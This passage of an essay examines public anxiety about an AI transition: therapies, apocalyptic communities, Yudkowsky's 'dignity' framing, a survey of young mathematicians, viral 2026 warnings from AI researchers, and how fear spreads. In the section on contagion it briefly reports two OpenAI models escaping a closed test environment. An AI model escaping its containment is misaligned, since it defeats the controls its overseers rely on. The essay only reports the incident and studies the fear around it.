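Some of the therapies Jo recommends try to change the patient's forecast. In cognitive behavioural therapy, the therapist and patient examine a frightening thought and look for a more balanced one. Jo's example is a patient who thinks AI will completely replace his job, then comes to think it may automate some tasks while his judgment and sense of responsibility remain crucial. But the second thought is also a forecast, and if it proves wrong two years later, he will have lost his job and will probably no longer trust the therapist.

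In gradual exposure, a patient who dreads AI tools starts with easy tasks, such as summarising a document, and finds that nothing terrible happens. This should help people who are afraid of the software, but it can't reassure someone who fears extinction, because pessimists also expect today's systems to summarise documents without incident.

Acceptance and commitment therapy seems better suited to her. The patient learns to notice a thought as a thought, so that "AI will kill us all" becomes "I am having the thought that AI will kill us all", without having to decide whether it's true. The aim is for her to stop spending her evening caught up in the thought, ask what she cares about, and do some of it while still anxious. For the helpless reader that might mean marking essays properly again, or going to the campaign's Tuesday meeting. Meaning-centred psychotherapy, which William Breitbart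 and his colleagues developed for people with advanced cancer, also works without a promise that things will turn out well. Jo suggests it for people who feel worthless without their jobs.

Her most practical advice is to choose a few reliable sources, limit the time spent on them and read nothing about AI before bed. Patients lose little by following this advice, whatever the truth about AI, because they can read the same forecasts earlier in the day.

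Jo also wants patients to regain a sense of control, which therapists need to encourage with some care. The people in Glass and Singer's noise experiments felt better because they had a button to stop the noise, even though they never pressed it, and a therapist could produce the same relief by exaggerating a patient's influence over AI companies. It is more honest to start with things the patient does control, like her sleep, her reading and her share of a group's work.

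Jo acknowledges that few researchers have tested treatments for AI anxiety. The case for these therapies rests mainly on how well they work for other kinds of anxiety. That evidence is a reasonable starting point for treating insomnia and compulsive checking, which look much the same whatever the worry is about, but it is weaker support for treating despair about humanity's future.

### Communities that expected it early

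Some people have expected an AI transition for decades, and scholars of religion noticed them well before pollsters did. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) compared popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In the ancient texts, God will soon defeat evil, found a perfect kingdom and give people glorified bodies to live in it forever. In the modern books, evolving technology will soon free people from the limits of their bodies, and they will live forever as software in a virtual world. Both present the outcome as fixed in advance, so Kurzweil's readers were learning an optimistic fatalism about technology long before most people had heard a pessimistic version.

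The forecasts can resemble prophecy and still rest on good evidence, and the way to find out is to look at the evidence. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, call AI a "millenarian project" partly because machines as intelligent as people always seem to lie in the future. That point has weakened since, as AI systems have taken over more work that once needed human intelligence.

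Geraci's evidence on how far the ideas had spread is mixed. In a survey he advertised on robotics websites, 30% of hobbyists had read at least one of the books, though hobbyists who care about the subject were presumably more likely to answer. When he visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed the claims.

The anthropologist Beth Singler sees anxiety behind both hope and fear of AI, a view she based on fieldwork she published in 2019. She attended a two-day conference of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. About 60 people came, mostly young men at university. One speaker called for an end to all suffering and told the audience that writing journal articles was not enough. Singler called the mood existential hope.

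She found existential despair on LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking where members often discuss AI. In 2010 a member had suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, banned the topic, writing that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. He gave no details, so we can't tell how many people suffered or how badly. But the episode shows that an argument about superintelligence can frighten people who take it seriously, even when no such machine exists.

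Singler mostly read the forum without taking part, so she saw only what members chose to post. She also counts the transhumanists' hope as a sign of anxiety, because they were unhappy with the world as it is. By that standard, both hope and despair confirm the theory, and it's hard to think of a mood that would count against it. Her more useful observation is that strong feelings about the future came with calls to act in both groups, so despair about AI does not always lead to passivity.

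### Dying with dignity or playing to one's outs

Yudkowsky had spent two decades on the problem of making a superintelligent machine safe when he wrote in "Death with Dignity" (2022) that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve it. He published the post on April Fools' Day, but he has argued for much the same pessimism ever since. He thought survival was too unlikely to serve as a motive, so he proposed that people work to make humanity's failure more dignified, and he defined dignity as an increase in the log odds of survival.

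The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Doubling the odds earns one "bit" of dignity:

*bits of dignity = log₂(odds after ÷ odds before)*

Suppose a research project doubles the odds of survival from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The probability of survival rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, which feels like nothing, but doubling the odds counts as a gain of one bit. If the odds start at 1 to 2, a project that brings them to 1 to 1 also gains one bit, although it raises the probability from 33% to 50%.

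If people know what each project would achieve, they should choose the same one whether they measure progress in bits or in percentage points. Everyone in a given world starts from the same odds, so the project that adds the most bits also adds the most probability. The unit changes only how the gain feels, and a person who would give up when it is stated as 0.1 percentage points may keep going when it is stated as one bit.

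Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, answered within days in "Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs". In card games, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still save her, and she plays to them by acting as though one of them is coming. Both men wanted people to do whatever gives humanity the best chance, but they disagreed about which frame of mind would keep people doing it.

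Working for dignity has the advantage that the reason to work doesn't depend on the forecast. Someone who works only because she expects to win loses part of her reason with every bad forecast. Yudkowsky also worried that people who cling to hope talk themselves into convenient assumptions, or into desperate schemes that make things worse. But many people hear "death with dignity" as advice to stop fighting, despite how the formula defines it. Looking for outs has the advantage of directing their attention to the situations in which their work would matter.

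Ladish tries to preserve what the psychological models call response efficacy by finding actions that could still work. Yudkowsky tries to do without it and rely on values instead, much like a therapist who uses acceptance and commitment therapy. Witte's model supports Ladish's approach, because it predicts that people who see no effective response will manage their fear instead of the danger. But Witte's students were deciding whether to use condoms, and presumably few of them had built their lives around the problem, as Yudkowsky has. Aiming for dignity may suit a small number of committed people, and nearly everyone else may need an out.

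Posts on the forum can't show which ways of coping work, because people who lost heart and left aren't there to report it. Those who still post will tend to say that their own way works. A fair test would follow a group of newcomers for several years, including those who leave.

Another forum member, who works in psychiatry, described being worried about AI for years. The writer's right to stay in a richer, safer country depends on having a job, which AI might take. The writer could prepare for that by saving money and seeking citizenship. There seemed to be nothing to do about extinction, and the writer's advice was to try not to think about it, put the energy into work or pleasure, and see a doctor if the worry becomes unbearable. One client had paid the writer for therapy about the singularity, and it helped mainly because talking helps. The same person can therefore cope with one part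 of the transition by acting and with another by trying not to think about it, so it's a mistake to classify people as either active or resigned.

### Mathematicians in 2026

Part of the transition has already arrived for research mathematicians. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) reports that AI has begun to solve long-standing open problems one after another, and that a model can now produce a decent result within an hour. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released ten new results. The next day, according to Coda Story, Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, called language models an existential threat to the mathematical community and wrote that she and top mathematicians she knew were "crashing out".

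Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked how widespread such feelings were. Their paper *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026) draws on 268 anonymous answers from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) reports that about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and 9% said it had risen. In the same survey, 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 10% felt more motivated.

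The question about staying recorded the direction of the change but not its size. A student whose estimated chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% gave the same answer as one whose chance fell from 90% to 10%. If all of the 70% lost five percentage points, 3 or 4 more people in every hundred would leave, and if they all lost fifty points, 35 more would. Romero calls the result a picture of a dying field, but concedes that it records the odds young mathematicians give themselves, which may not match what they end up doing.

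Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 81% of respondents had considered changing their career or academic plans because of AI, but only about 8%, roughly twenty people, had decided to. More than half were undecided. Some had stopped talking about unfinished research for fear that a colleague would have an AI model solve the problem first. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reports that about 17% were paying $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT, although more than half of those who used AI for research disliked doing so. The subscription is a considerable expense for someone living on a student stipend.

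The survey's origins probably pushed the figures up. The three students first meant it for their own department, to collect material for a letter about the problems AI was causing, and it then spread to nearly 60 institutions. People with problems had more reason to fill it in. Suppose mathematicians whose prospects had worsened were three times as likely to answer as the others. Then a survey result of 70% would mean a true figure of about 44%:

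*(3 × 44) ÷ (3 × 44 + 56) ≈ 70%*

That would still be a lot of people for a change over a couple of months. Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds more results, so the mood may have worsened since.

Mathematicians interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* were more cheerful. Its reporter spoke to more than 20 in Philadelphia, and many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work, at least in the near future. This is compatible with the other finding, since those interviewed included prominent professors, who already have jobs, and someone can find AI useful in her research this year while expecting that no university will hire her in three years. Some of the 70% may also have made new plans and not be distressed about their lower chance of staying in mathematics.

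Older mathematicians have tried to comfort younger ones, and they run into the same difficulty as the therapists. In October, Madore (2026), in *Letter to a worried student*, refused to promise that things would turn out well and admitted that he was extremely concerned too. He argued instead that understanding is a human activity, and that solving a problem serves no purpose unless some human understands the solution. This comfort doesn't rely on machines staying bad at anything, so it would hold however capable new models became, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a salary. Etingof and Gerovitch go further and propose that universities change what they reward, with departments hiring people for their talks, discussions and mentoring as well as their papers. Unlike therapy, this would make some of the students' fears less realistic.

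There is much less evidence that people have changed their savings or family plans because of AI. The forum member who thought about saving money is only one person, as is a Twitter user in a 2018 exchange quoted by Singler, who chose not to have children because an AI might torment them. Bank records and birth rates would be better evidence. Economists have used data of this kind to study saving under the threat of nuclear war.

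### What AI researchers worry about most

Most people who work on AI seem to worry about things other than extinction. A team at University College London asked researchers in more than 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers analysed mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned the problem of keeping AI aligned with human values and under control. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

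At most 12% of the answers concern the expected transition, even counting those about human disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified dangers along with the first two groups. The researchers who resign from AI companies and warn the public are therefore probably not typical of their field.

But the question asked only for people's greatest worry. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction in thirty years may still write "misinformation" because she sees it every day. Many American voters likewise thought extinction likely but ranked other issues first. The answers support Karanam's conclusion that most of these researchers were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios, but not the stronger claim that researchers think the risk is small.

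Self-selection may work in the opposite direction here than it did in the mathematicians' survey, because the invitation came from a centre for responsible innovation and may have appealed most to researchers who already think about misuse and fairness. The same researchers might also answer differently today, since Karanam read their answers in the summer of 2025, a year before AI began to unsettle the mathematicians.

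## How fear of AI spreads

Few AI researchers name extinction as their greatest worry, but a post warning of it by one researcher, Jacob Coxon, had 169 million views within five days in September 2026. How such a warning affects the public depends on who repeats it, how they reword it, how often people come across it and whether others seem to believe it. Psychologists and sociologists have studied all of these factors, though rarely in relation to AI.

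### An essay and a resignation

On 10 February 2026, Matt Shumer, the head of an AI company, posted an essay called "Something Big Is Happening" on X. The version that Fortune printed the next day, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), compared the moment to February 2020, when few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric. Two days after he posted the essay, X's counter showed 73 million views, according to *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026). That Saturday, the columnist Peggy Noonan wrote about the essay in the Wall Street Journal. The blog post *Peak AI Panic is Back* (2026) describes the second half of her column as little more than a paraphrase of Shumer's essay. On 20 February, Chilson and Frazier (2026) published a reply, also called *Something big is happening in AI*. They agreed that AI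 could do complex tasks very fast but called the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. On the evening of 8 September, California time, he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want), replied the same evening that Coxon was right. Stewartson (2026), in *AI could kill all humans!*, reproduces the reply, in which Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The story then moved quickly:

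- 9 September: Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that three of the company's researchers had gone public. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".
- 10 September: an Associated Press story by Huamani (2026) gave other outlets a ready-made report. The Daily Wire (2026) complained that a "random guy" had been on nearly every television station. Within about two days of the post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".
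- 11 September: President Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about extinction.
- 12 September: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in favour of slowing down, and Coxon told the BBC that people building AI were "genuinely frightened".

The dates for the last two days come from *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026). The next table shows how many times X displayed these warnings and two earlier ones. The figures for the earlier resignations come from *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and those for Coxon come from *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

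| Warning | Posted | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, leaving OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, leaving Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in two days |
| Shumer's essay | 10 February 2026 | 73 million in two days |
| Coxon's resignation | 8 September 2026 | 115 million by 9 September, 169 million by 13 September |
| Hubinger's reply | 8 September 2026 | 37 million by 10 September |

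A view means only that a post appeared on a screen, so one person can account for several views. *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026) doubts that many people read all 5,000 words of Shumer's essay. Lichtenberg treats Coxon's view count as "over 100 million accounts" telling us that the subject is now respectable, but people also look at posts they find ridiculous.

The public mood probably helped Coxon reach a large audience. Lichtenberg points out that Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so Coxon, unlike Leike, had an audience that already distrusted the industry. But mood doesn't fully explain differences in reach. Shumer's essay got about seventy times as many views as Sharma's resignation in the same month, and the mood can't have changed that much in between.

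Viewers' eagerness to pass the warnings on doesn't explain the gap in views either. Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts, one for every 200 views. Hubinger's had 8,720, one for every 4,300 views, so each view of Sharma's post was about twenty times as likely to produce a repost. Most likely, X's feed and the news put Hubinger's reply in front of many people who do not normally follow AI researchers. That fits a study of a billion cascades on Twitter (now X), in which Sharad Goel and colleagues (2016) found that popularity depended mostly on the size of the largest single broadcast, and much less on long chains of people passing something on.

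### Who enlarges a danger and who shrinks it

Social amplification of risk is the process by which media, institutions and conversation make a danger seem larger or smaller. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) introduced the idea to explain why some risks that experts consider minor cause an uproar. Its main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the plant's owner, brought stricter rules and turned people against nuclear power. The paper also describes the reverse, called attenuation, in which people worry little about risks that kill many, such as radon in houses and driving without a seat belt.

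Kasperson and colleagues describe how news of a danger passes through "stations", such as scientists, public agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends. Each station selects part of what it receives, interprets it, attaches values or symbols to it and sends on a new message. A claim becomes more believable when several sources repeat it, and people are less likely to filter out a message from an independent scientist than an industry press release. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols was the most powerful way to change a message's effect.

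Coxon's warning had several of these advantages. It came from a scientist, a more senior one confirmed it within hours, and his resignation made it look unlike company publicity. Agencies also took it up. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the resignation in its database of AI incidents and hazards, which also includes harm that AI systems have actually done. The entry, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), has a summary written by AI.

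Journalists mostly reported the threat. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not told people what to do about it. In Witte's model, a warning without such advice is the kind most likely to make people manage their fear instead of the danger.

Other public figures played down the danger. Trump dismissed it, and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Guardian that *Terminator* scenarios distract from real issues. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts public talk about AI into hype, doom, denial and normalcy, of which the last two presumably calm people down. Everyday experience may do the same, because it is hard to be terrified of a tool used for ordinary tasks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that most people find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search.

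The word "amplification" is hard to apply to AI, though, because nobody knows how large the danger is. Judging whether a patient's worry is out of proportion raises the same difficulty. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% will see September as the end of a decade of attenuation, while someone who puts it at zero will see only amplification. Kasperson and colleagues would not see this as a problem, since they denied that there is any "true" risk separate from the way society experiences it. They also called their scheme "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict anything. Researchers still use it, as in *Media amplification under the floodlight* (2025), a study of twenty years of American risk news. The scheme is a good list of places to look, but it can't show whether the public is too frightened.

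### What happens to a warning on the way

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) studied how a message changes as people pass it on, as in the children's game of telephone. They put 154 people in 14 chains. The first person in each chain read four articles on the dangers and advantages of a technology. In half the chains this was nuclear energy, which people tend to dread, and in the other half food additives, which they dread less. The first person then wrote a message to the second, who saw only that message and wrote a new one to the third, and so on for eight links. At the sixth link, each chain split into two branches. The sixth person in one branch got the fifth person's message and the original articles, while the sixth person in the other got only the message.

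Overall, 74% of the statements people wrote about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% of those about food additives. Messages about nuclear energy grew more negative along the chain, while those about food additives showed no reliable trend. People who received more negative messages became more worried. Those who already knew more about the subject changed their minds less.

Rereading the original articles made people more accurate, but it did not reliably make the nuclear messages less negative. In the branch that reread them, 20% of statements were distorted versions of earlier ones, compared with 61% in the other branch. This suggests that if the schoolteacher sends a frightened friend a balanced explainer on AI, the friend may get her facts right but stay just as gloomy.

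But that comparison included only seven messages in each branch, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. The claim that dread makes messages worsen faster is also weakly supported, because the direct test of whether the two topics developed differently along the chain showed no reliable difference.

Statements like Hubinger's reply are easily distorted when retold. He gave a personal estimate with a number and a time limit, and even a 20% chance of extinction within the decade would leave an 80% chance of avoiding it. The Axios headline kept the word "could" but dropped the number, the time limit and the fact that this was a personal estimate. After a Politico poll that month, one outlet wrote of "moderate risk" where another wrote "terrified". Accounts also differed on neutral details. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months according to his Axios interview, but roughly two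 according to Stewartson.

But on X, unlike in the laboratory, anyone can repost the original. Most accounts of Coxon's resignation, even hostile ones, reproduce his words intact. Distortion is probably worse when the teacher describes the post to her colleagues at lunch.

### Hours of coverage

People can also encounter the same warning repeatedly. The best-known study of repeated exposure concerns the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. Two to four weeks after the bombing, Holman, Garfin and Silver (2014) surveyed 4,675 adults in Boston, New York and the rest of the country for *Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings*. The average score on their scale of acute stress was 43. After adjustment for earlier mental health and other differences, people who had followed the coverage for six or more hours a day in the first week scored 15.6 points higher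 than those who had followed it for less than an hour and a half. Direct exposure to the bombing was associated with an increase of only 5.7 points.

The survey's "direct exposure" group included people who had someone close to them at the bombing site. About 9.6% of respondents counted as directly exposed, but only 1.15% had been at or near the site themselves. The survey therefore mostly compares heavy viewers with people who had a friend or relative there, though it is often cited as showing that watching the bombing was worse than being there. *It matters what you see*, a later paper by the same team, says much the same.

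The study also does not show that the coverage caused the stress, since frightened people may watch more. Holman and colleagues had records of respondents' mental health and television habits from before the bombing, so they could rule out some explanations, but Roxane Cohen Silver, one of the three researchers, told The Conversation that the conclusions were not causal.

A follow-up suggests that media exposure and worry increase each other. *Media exposure to mass violence events can fuel a cycle of distress* followed 4,165 Americans for three years, until after the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting. Psychiatric News (2019) reports that people who saw more coverage of the Boston Marathon bombing worried more about future events, even two years later. Those who worried more also watched more coverage of the Orlando shooting, and were more distressed afterward.

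A reader who feels helpless and goes through every new warning late at night may be in such a cycle. Worry about the future drives it, and AI gives people plenty to worry about. But the Boston coverage showed bloodshed in the street, whereas most AI coverage consists of people talking. And only 4.5% of the Boston sample had high acute stress, which Holman and colleagues called "tremendous population resilience". Researchers could test how much the AI news itself contributes by asking a random half of a group of worried readers to stop following it for a month, then comparing how the two halves slept.

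### Speaking up once others have

In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described what they called an availability cascade. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example. The more people talk about a danger, the more easily examples come to mind, so it seems more likely and people talk about it more. Kuran and Sunstein gave two reasons this continues. Some people have little information of their own and reasonably assume that so many others must know something. Others join in to win approval, or keep quiet to avoid ridicule.

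A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, as Lichtenberg notes, so its size doesn't show whether the warning is true. Chance also affects what spreads. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) offered more than 14,000 people a choice of 48 unknown songs and put some of the participants into eight groups, where they could see what others in their own group had downloaded. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but most of the others could end up almost anywhere in the popularity rankings. The attention Sharma and Coxon received might also have depended on chance, although Coxon accused two companies by name and had a senior colleague's public support within hours.

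Fear of ridicule matters inside AI companies too. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers phrase things sensibly for the press and "express fear privately". Suppose that is true, and that 100 employees of an AI company all privately think the danger is grave. Each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must speak out before she will. The example is adapted from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), in which 100 people decide whether to join a riot.

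If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 speaks out alone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 have spoken. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still speaks, but nobody is willing to be the second. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Newspapers would report a revolt of insiders in the first case and a lone eccentric in the second, although the two groups hold the same opinion about AI.

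The result does not depend on having exactly one person at each threshold. Let *r* be the share who have spoken so far and *F(r)* the share whose threshold is at or below *r*. Then:

*share speaking next = F(share speaking now)*

The process stops when the two sides are equal. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25%, it stops at about 6% of the group when the standard deviation is 12.2 points, but nearly everyone speaks when it is 12.3 points.

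Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what the members of a crowd want from what the crowd does. The silence of AI researchers before September is therefore weak evidence that they were calm, and those who suddenly spoke out afterwards may have been alarmed for some time. Leike and Sharma may have had as many sympathisers as Coxon did.

Nobody has measured these thresholds, so one can invent a set to fit any outcome. The model also gives everyone equal influence, but Hubinger's rank probably gave him more than a dozen junior colleagues would have had. Others had also spoken before Coxon. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development, which may already have made speaking out feel safer. An anonymous survey could test this explanation by asking employees what they believe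 and how many colleagues would have to speak out before they would.

### Contagion or a response to the same evidence

Many people could have become more worried about AI in September by reacting separately to the same events, without influencing one another. The sociologist Max Weber illustrated this a century ago with the example of people on a street who all open their umbrellas at about the same time when it starts to rain. AI models were improving rapidly in 2026, and the July letter followed a report that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned.

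It can also be reasonable to worry because other people do. The teacher can't inspect a frontier model, so a researcher's warning gives her information, but she has to decide how many times to count it. Suppose she starts with a 10% chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9, and thinks a researcher is twice as likely to give a warning if the danger is real as if it isn't. Each independent warning then doubles her odds.

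- Three researchers who reached their views separately take her to odds of 8 to 9, or 47%.
- If the second and third are only repeating the first, she should stop at 2 to 9, or 18%.

People who are all trying to be sensible can still spread a good deal of fear if they hear one warning from three people and count it as three warnings. The warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and the two Anthropic researchers who backed them, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, are partly independent. Each knows the field at first hand, but they worked at the same company and will have heard many of the same arguments.

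The September posts contained little new evidence about what AI can do. But readers who had missed the earlier warnings learned that people in these companies believed such things, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence was informative even if others had said it before.

Researchers would need to know what the same people thought before and after, and which of them had seen the posts, to tell contagion from reasonable updating. Comparing people who saw the posts with people who didn't is unreliable, because those already interested in AI are more likely to see them. X could solve this by hiding the posts from a random sample of users for a few days. Researchers could then show some people a tenth repetition of Coxon's post and others a new warning from an unconnected expert. If both raise worry by about the same amount, the worry is spreading by contagion.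 People who are weighing evidence should also become less worried when they learn that three frightening articles all relied on one source.

Nobody has published data like these. SmarterArticles writes that belief in the danger rose "on cue" in September, but it cites only polls that used different questions. Answers to the one repeated question, on whether AI does more harm than good, hardly changed. The warnings reached many people but may have drawn attention more than they spread fear.

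### Is the fear a sales pitch?

Some critics think the AI industry itself feeds this fear. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball's October article in Prospect magazine, argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate for years. The industry drew on a long tradition of stories about thinking machines and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Ball thinks these men now believe the myth themselves. He objects less to the 10% figure than to the assumption that the people who build a technology know best what it will do to the world.

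Hamiel (2026) argues in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* that talk of doom is a boast to investors, because a machine that could wipe out humanity must be powerful, and powerful machines are profitable. Hamiel points out that Anthropic did not try to contradict Coxon. According to paddo, Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", while planning to keep building. Hamiel also describes a closed subculture in which people who talk about doom hear mostly from one another and win attention by making more alarming claims. Hubinger used to work at the research institute that Yudkowsky founded. Stewartson adds that Silicon Valley billionaires have paid for much of the movement.

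The charge that warnings about AI are a sales pitch implies that the people giving them should profit. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of recklessness is unlikely to raise their price. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. The companies didn't seem to welcome the publicity either. Axios described them as "in full panic" over how much the public disliked AI, even before Coxon resigned. Executives who stay have more to gain from looking both powerful and responsible, so the charge is more plausible against them than against people who leave.

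A sales pitch should also be stronger in public than in private. Coxon says the opposite, but he is only one witness. Internal messages, like those sometimes revealed in lawsuits, would be much better evidence.

Giving up shares doesn't answer the charge that the fear comes from a subculture, since people often make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. The charge would be weaker if experts who never belonged to the subculture reached similar estimates after examining the arguments. Hinton, who spent most of his career as a university researcher, is one example, but one person can't show how common this is among experts. Even if the fear did come from a subculture, the danger might still be real, just as epidemiologists can be right about a disease although they are a small group who read one another's papers.

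### Whether to expect mass panic

The classic example of mass panic is a radio play. On 30 October 1938, Orson Welles broadcast an adaptation of *The War of the Worlds* in the form of news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. The psychologist Hadley Cantril studied the aftermath in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). He estimated that six million people had heard the play, that 28% of them took it for news and that 70% of those were frightened or disturbed:

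*6 million × 0.28 × 0.70 ≈ 1.2 million people*

Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow disputed this account in 2013. On the night of the broadcast, a ratings service telephoned 5,000 households, and only 2% said they were listening to Welles. The poll behind Cantril's figures took place about six weeks later, when people had read a great deal about the broadcast and could easily believe they had heard it. Cantril's figure also counts anyone who felt frightened or disturbed, including people who stayed at home. His long interviews were mostly with people the play had upset. Pooley and Socolow think that newspapers exaggerated the panic because radio was taking their advertising. Some listeners really were terrified, but the newspapers seem to have done more than the play to create the story of mass flight.

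Research on real disasters supports the same conclusion. Sociologists usually reserve the word "panic" for headlong flight in which people stop caring about anyone else, and they seldom find it. John Drury and colleagues collected survivors' accounts of the 2005 London transport bombings and found many reports of strangers helping one another and few of selfishness. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli argued in 1954 that people panic only when they think that they are about to be trapped, that an escape route is open but closing, and that nobody will help them.

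When people expect an AI transition over months or years, a reader who feels powerless and perhaps alone has nowhere to run, so she is more likely to despair than to flee. SmarterArticles summed up the reaction in September as "Nothing happened". Its main evidence, a London protest with about 300 marchers, dates from February and so can't show how people responded to Coxon. Still, reports of the September coverage describe arguments, interviews and bills, but no mass flight.

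What people call panic could happen more easily in shops and banks. Shumer's toilet paper is a good example. Someone who doesn't fear a shortage, but expects her neighbours to clear the shelves, does well to get there first. A bank run works the same way. These are threshold problems, and each person in the queue may be behaving sensibly. Coxon told the BBC that some colleagues had looked at rural property, but a few people can do that without much effect on anyone else.

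Leaders who expect the public to panic can cause harm themselves. Disaster researchers have repeatedly found officials delaying or softening warnings to avoid alarming people, who then lose time to prepare. Coxon claims that executives tone down in public what they fear in private. If so, they may have several motives, but preventing panic is one of the weaker justifications.

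## Earlier threats that people waited for

Most people who expect an AI transition have done so for only a few years, so nobody knows how they will bear a long wait. Americans waited more than forty years for a nuclear war, and pollsters and psychologists questioned them throughout. People have also waited for automation to end work, for computers to fail on 1 January 2000, for the climate to change and for their own employers to dismiss them. Each case is evidence of how people behave before an event that may not come, though none of these threats closely resembles AI.

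### Expecting to die and carrying on

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies dating back to 1945, mostly surveys of American adults. On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. By the early 1980s, about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Fiske calculated that the average person was in effect reporting a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack.

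Yet people seldom thought or worried about nuclear war. In polls, 77% supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers, but most wrote no letters, joined no groups, gave no money and signed no petitions. Fiske compared them to a friend of hers with cancer, who had a one-in-three chance of dying, believed she could not change the odds and went on with her normal life. Some people called the friend brave, and others said she was in denial.

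Some psychiatrists attributed people's calm about nuclear war to "psychic numbing", meaning that people had suppressed a terror they must really feel. Fiske's simpler explanation was that most people pay little attention to politics of any kind, and that those who stayed calm did not expect their actions to have consequences. If they were right, their calm was not irrational. She returned to the point in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), where she found the gap between belief and action unsurprising because people treat other political issues the same way. She also warned that psychologists who work on nuclear war easily assume that everyone shares their sense of urgency, a mistake that people who write about AI anxiety could also make.

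The Argument's poll of American voters found much the same gap between expecting AI to cause human extinction and treating it as a leading issue. Voters who believe something alarming about AI and do nothing about it are therefore behaving as people usually do, and their inaction does not require an explanation specific to AI.

Surveys can't rule out numbing, because a person who has suppressed her terror will also tell a pollster that she rarely worries. Fiske thought somebody would have to interview a representative sample in depth to find out, which nobody had done. Psychologists mostly lost interest when the Cold War ended. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, searched for later research and found 256 suitable articles, many of them one-off studies with little connection to one another.

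### Activists and survivalists

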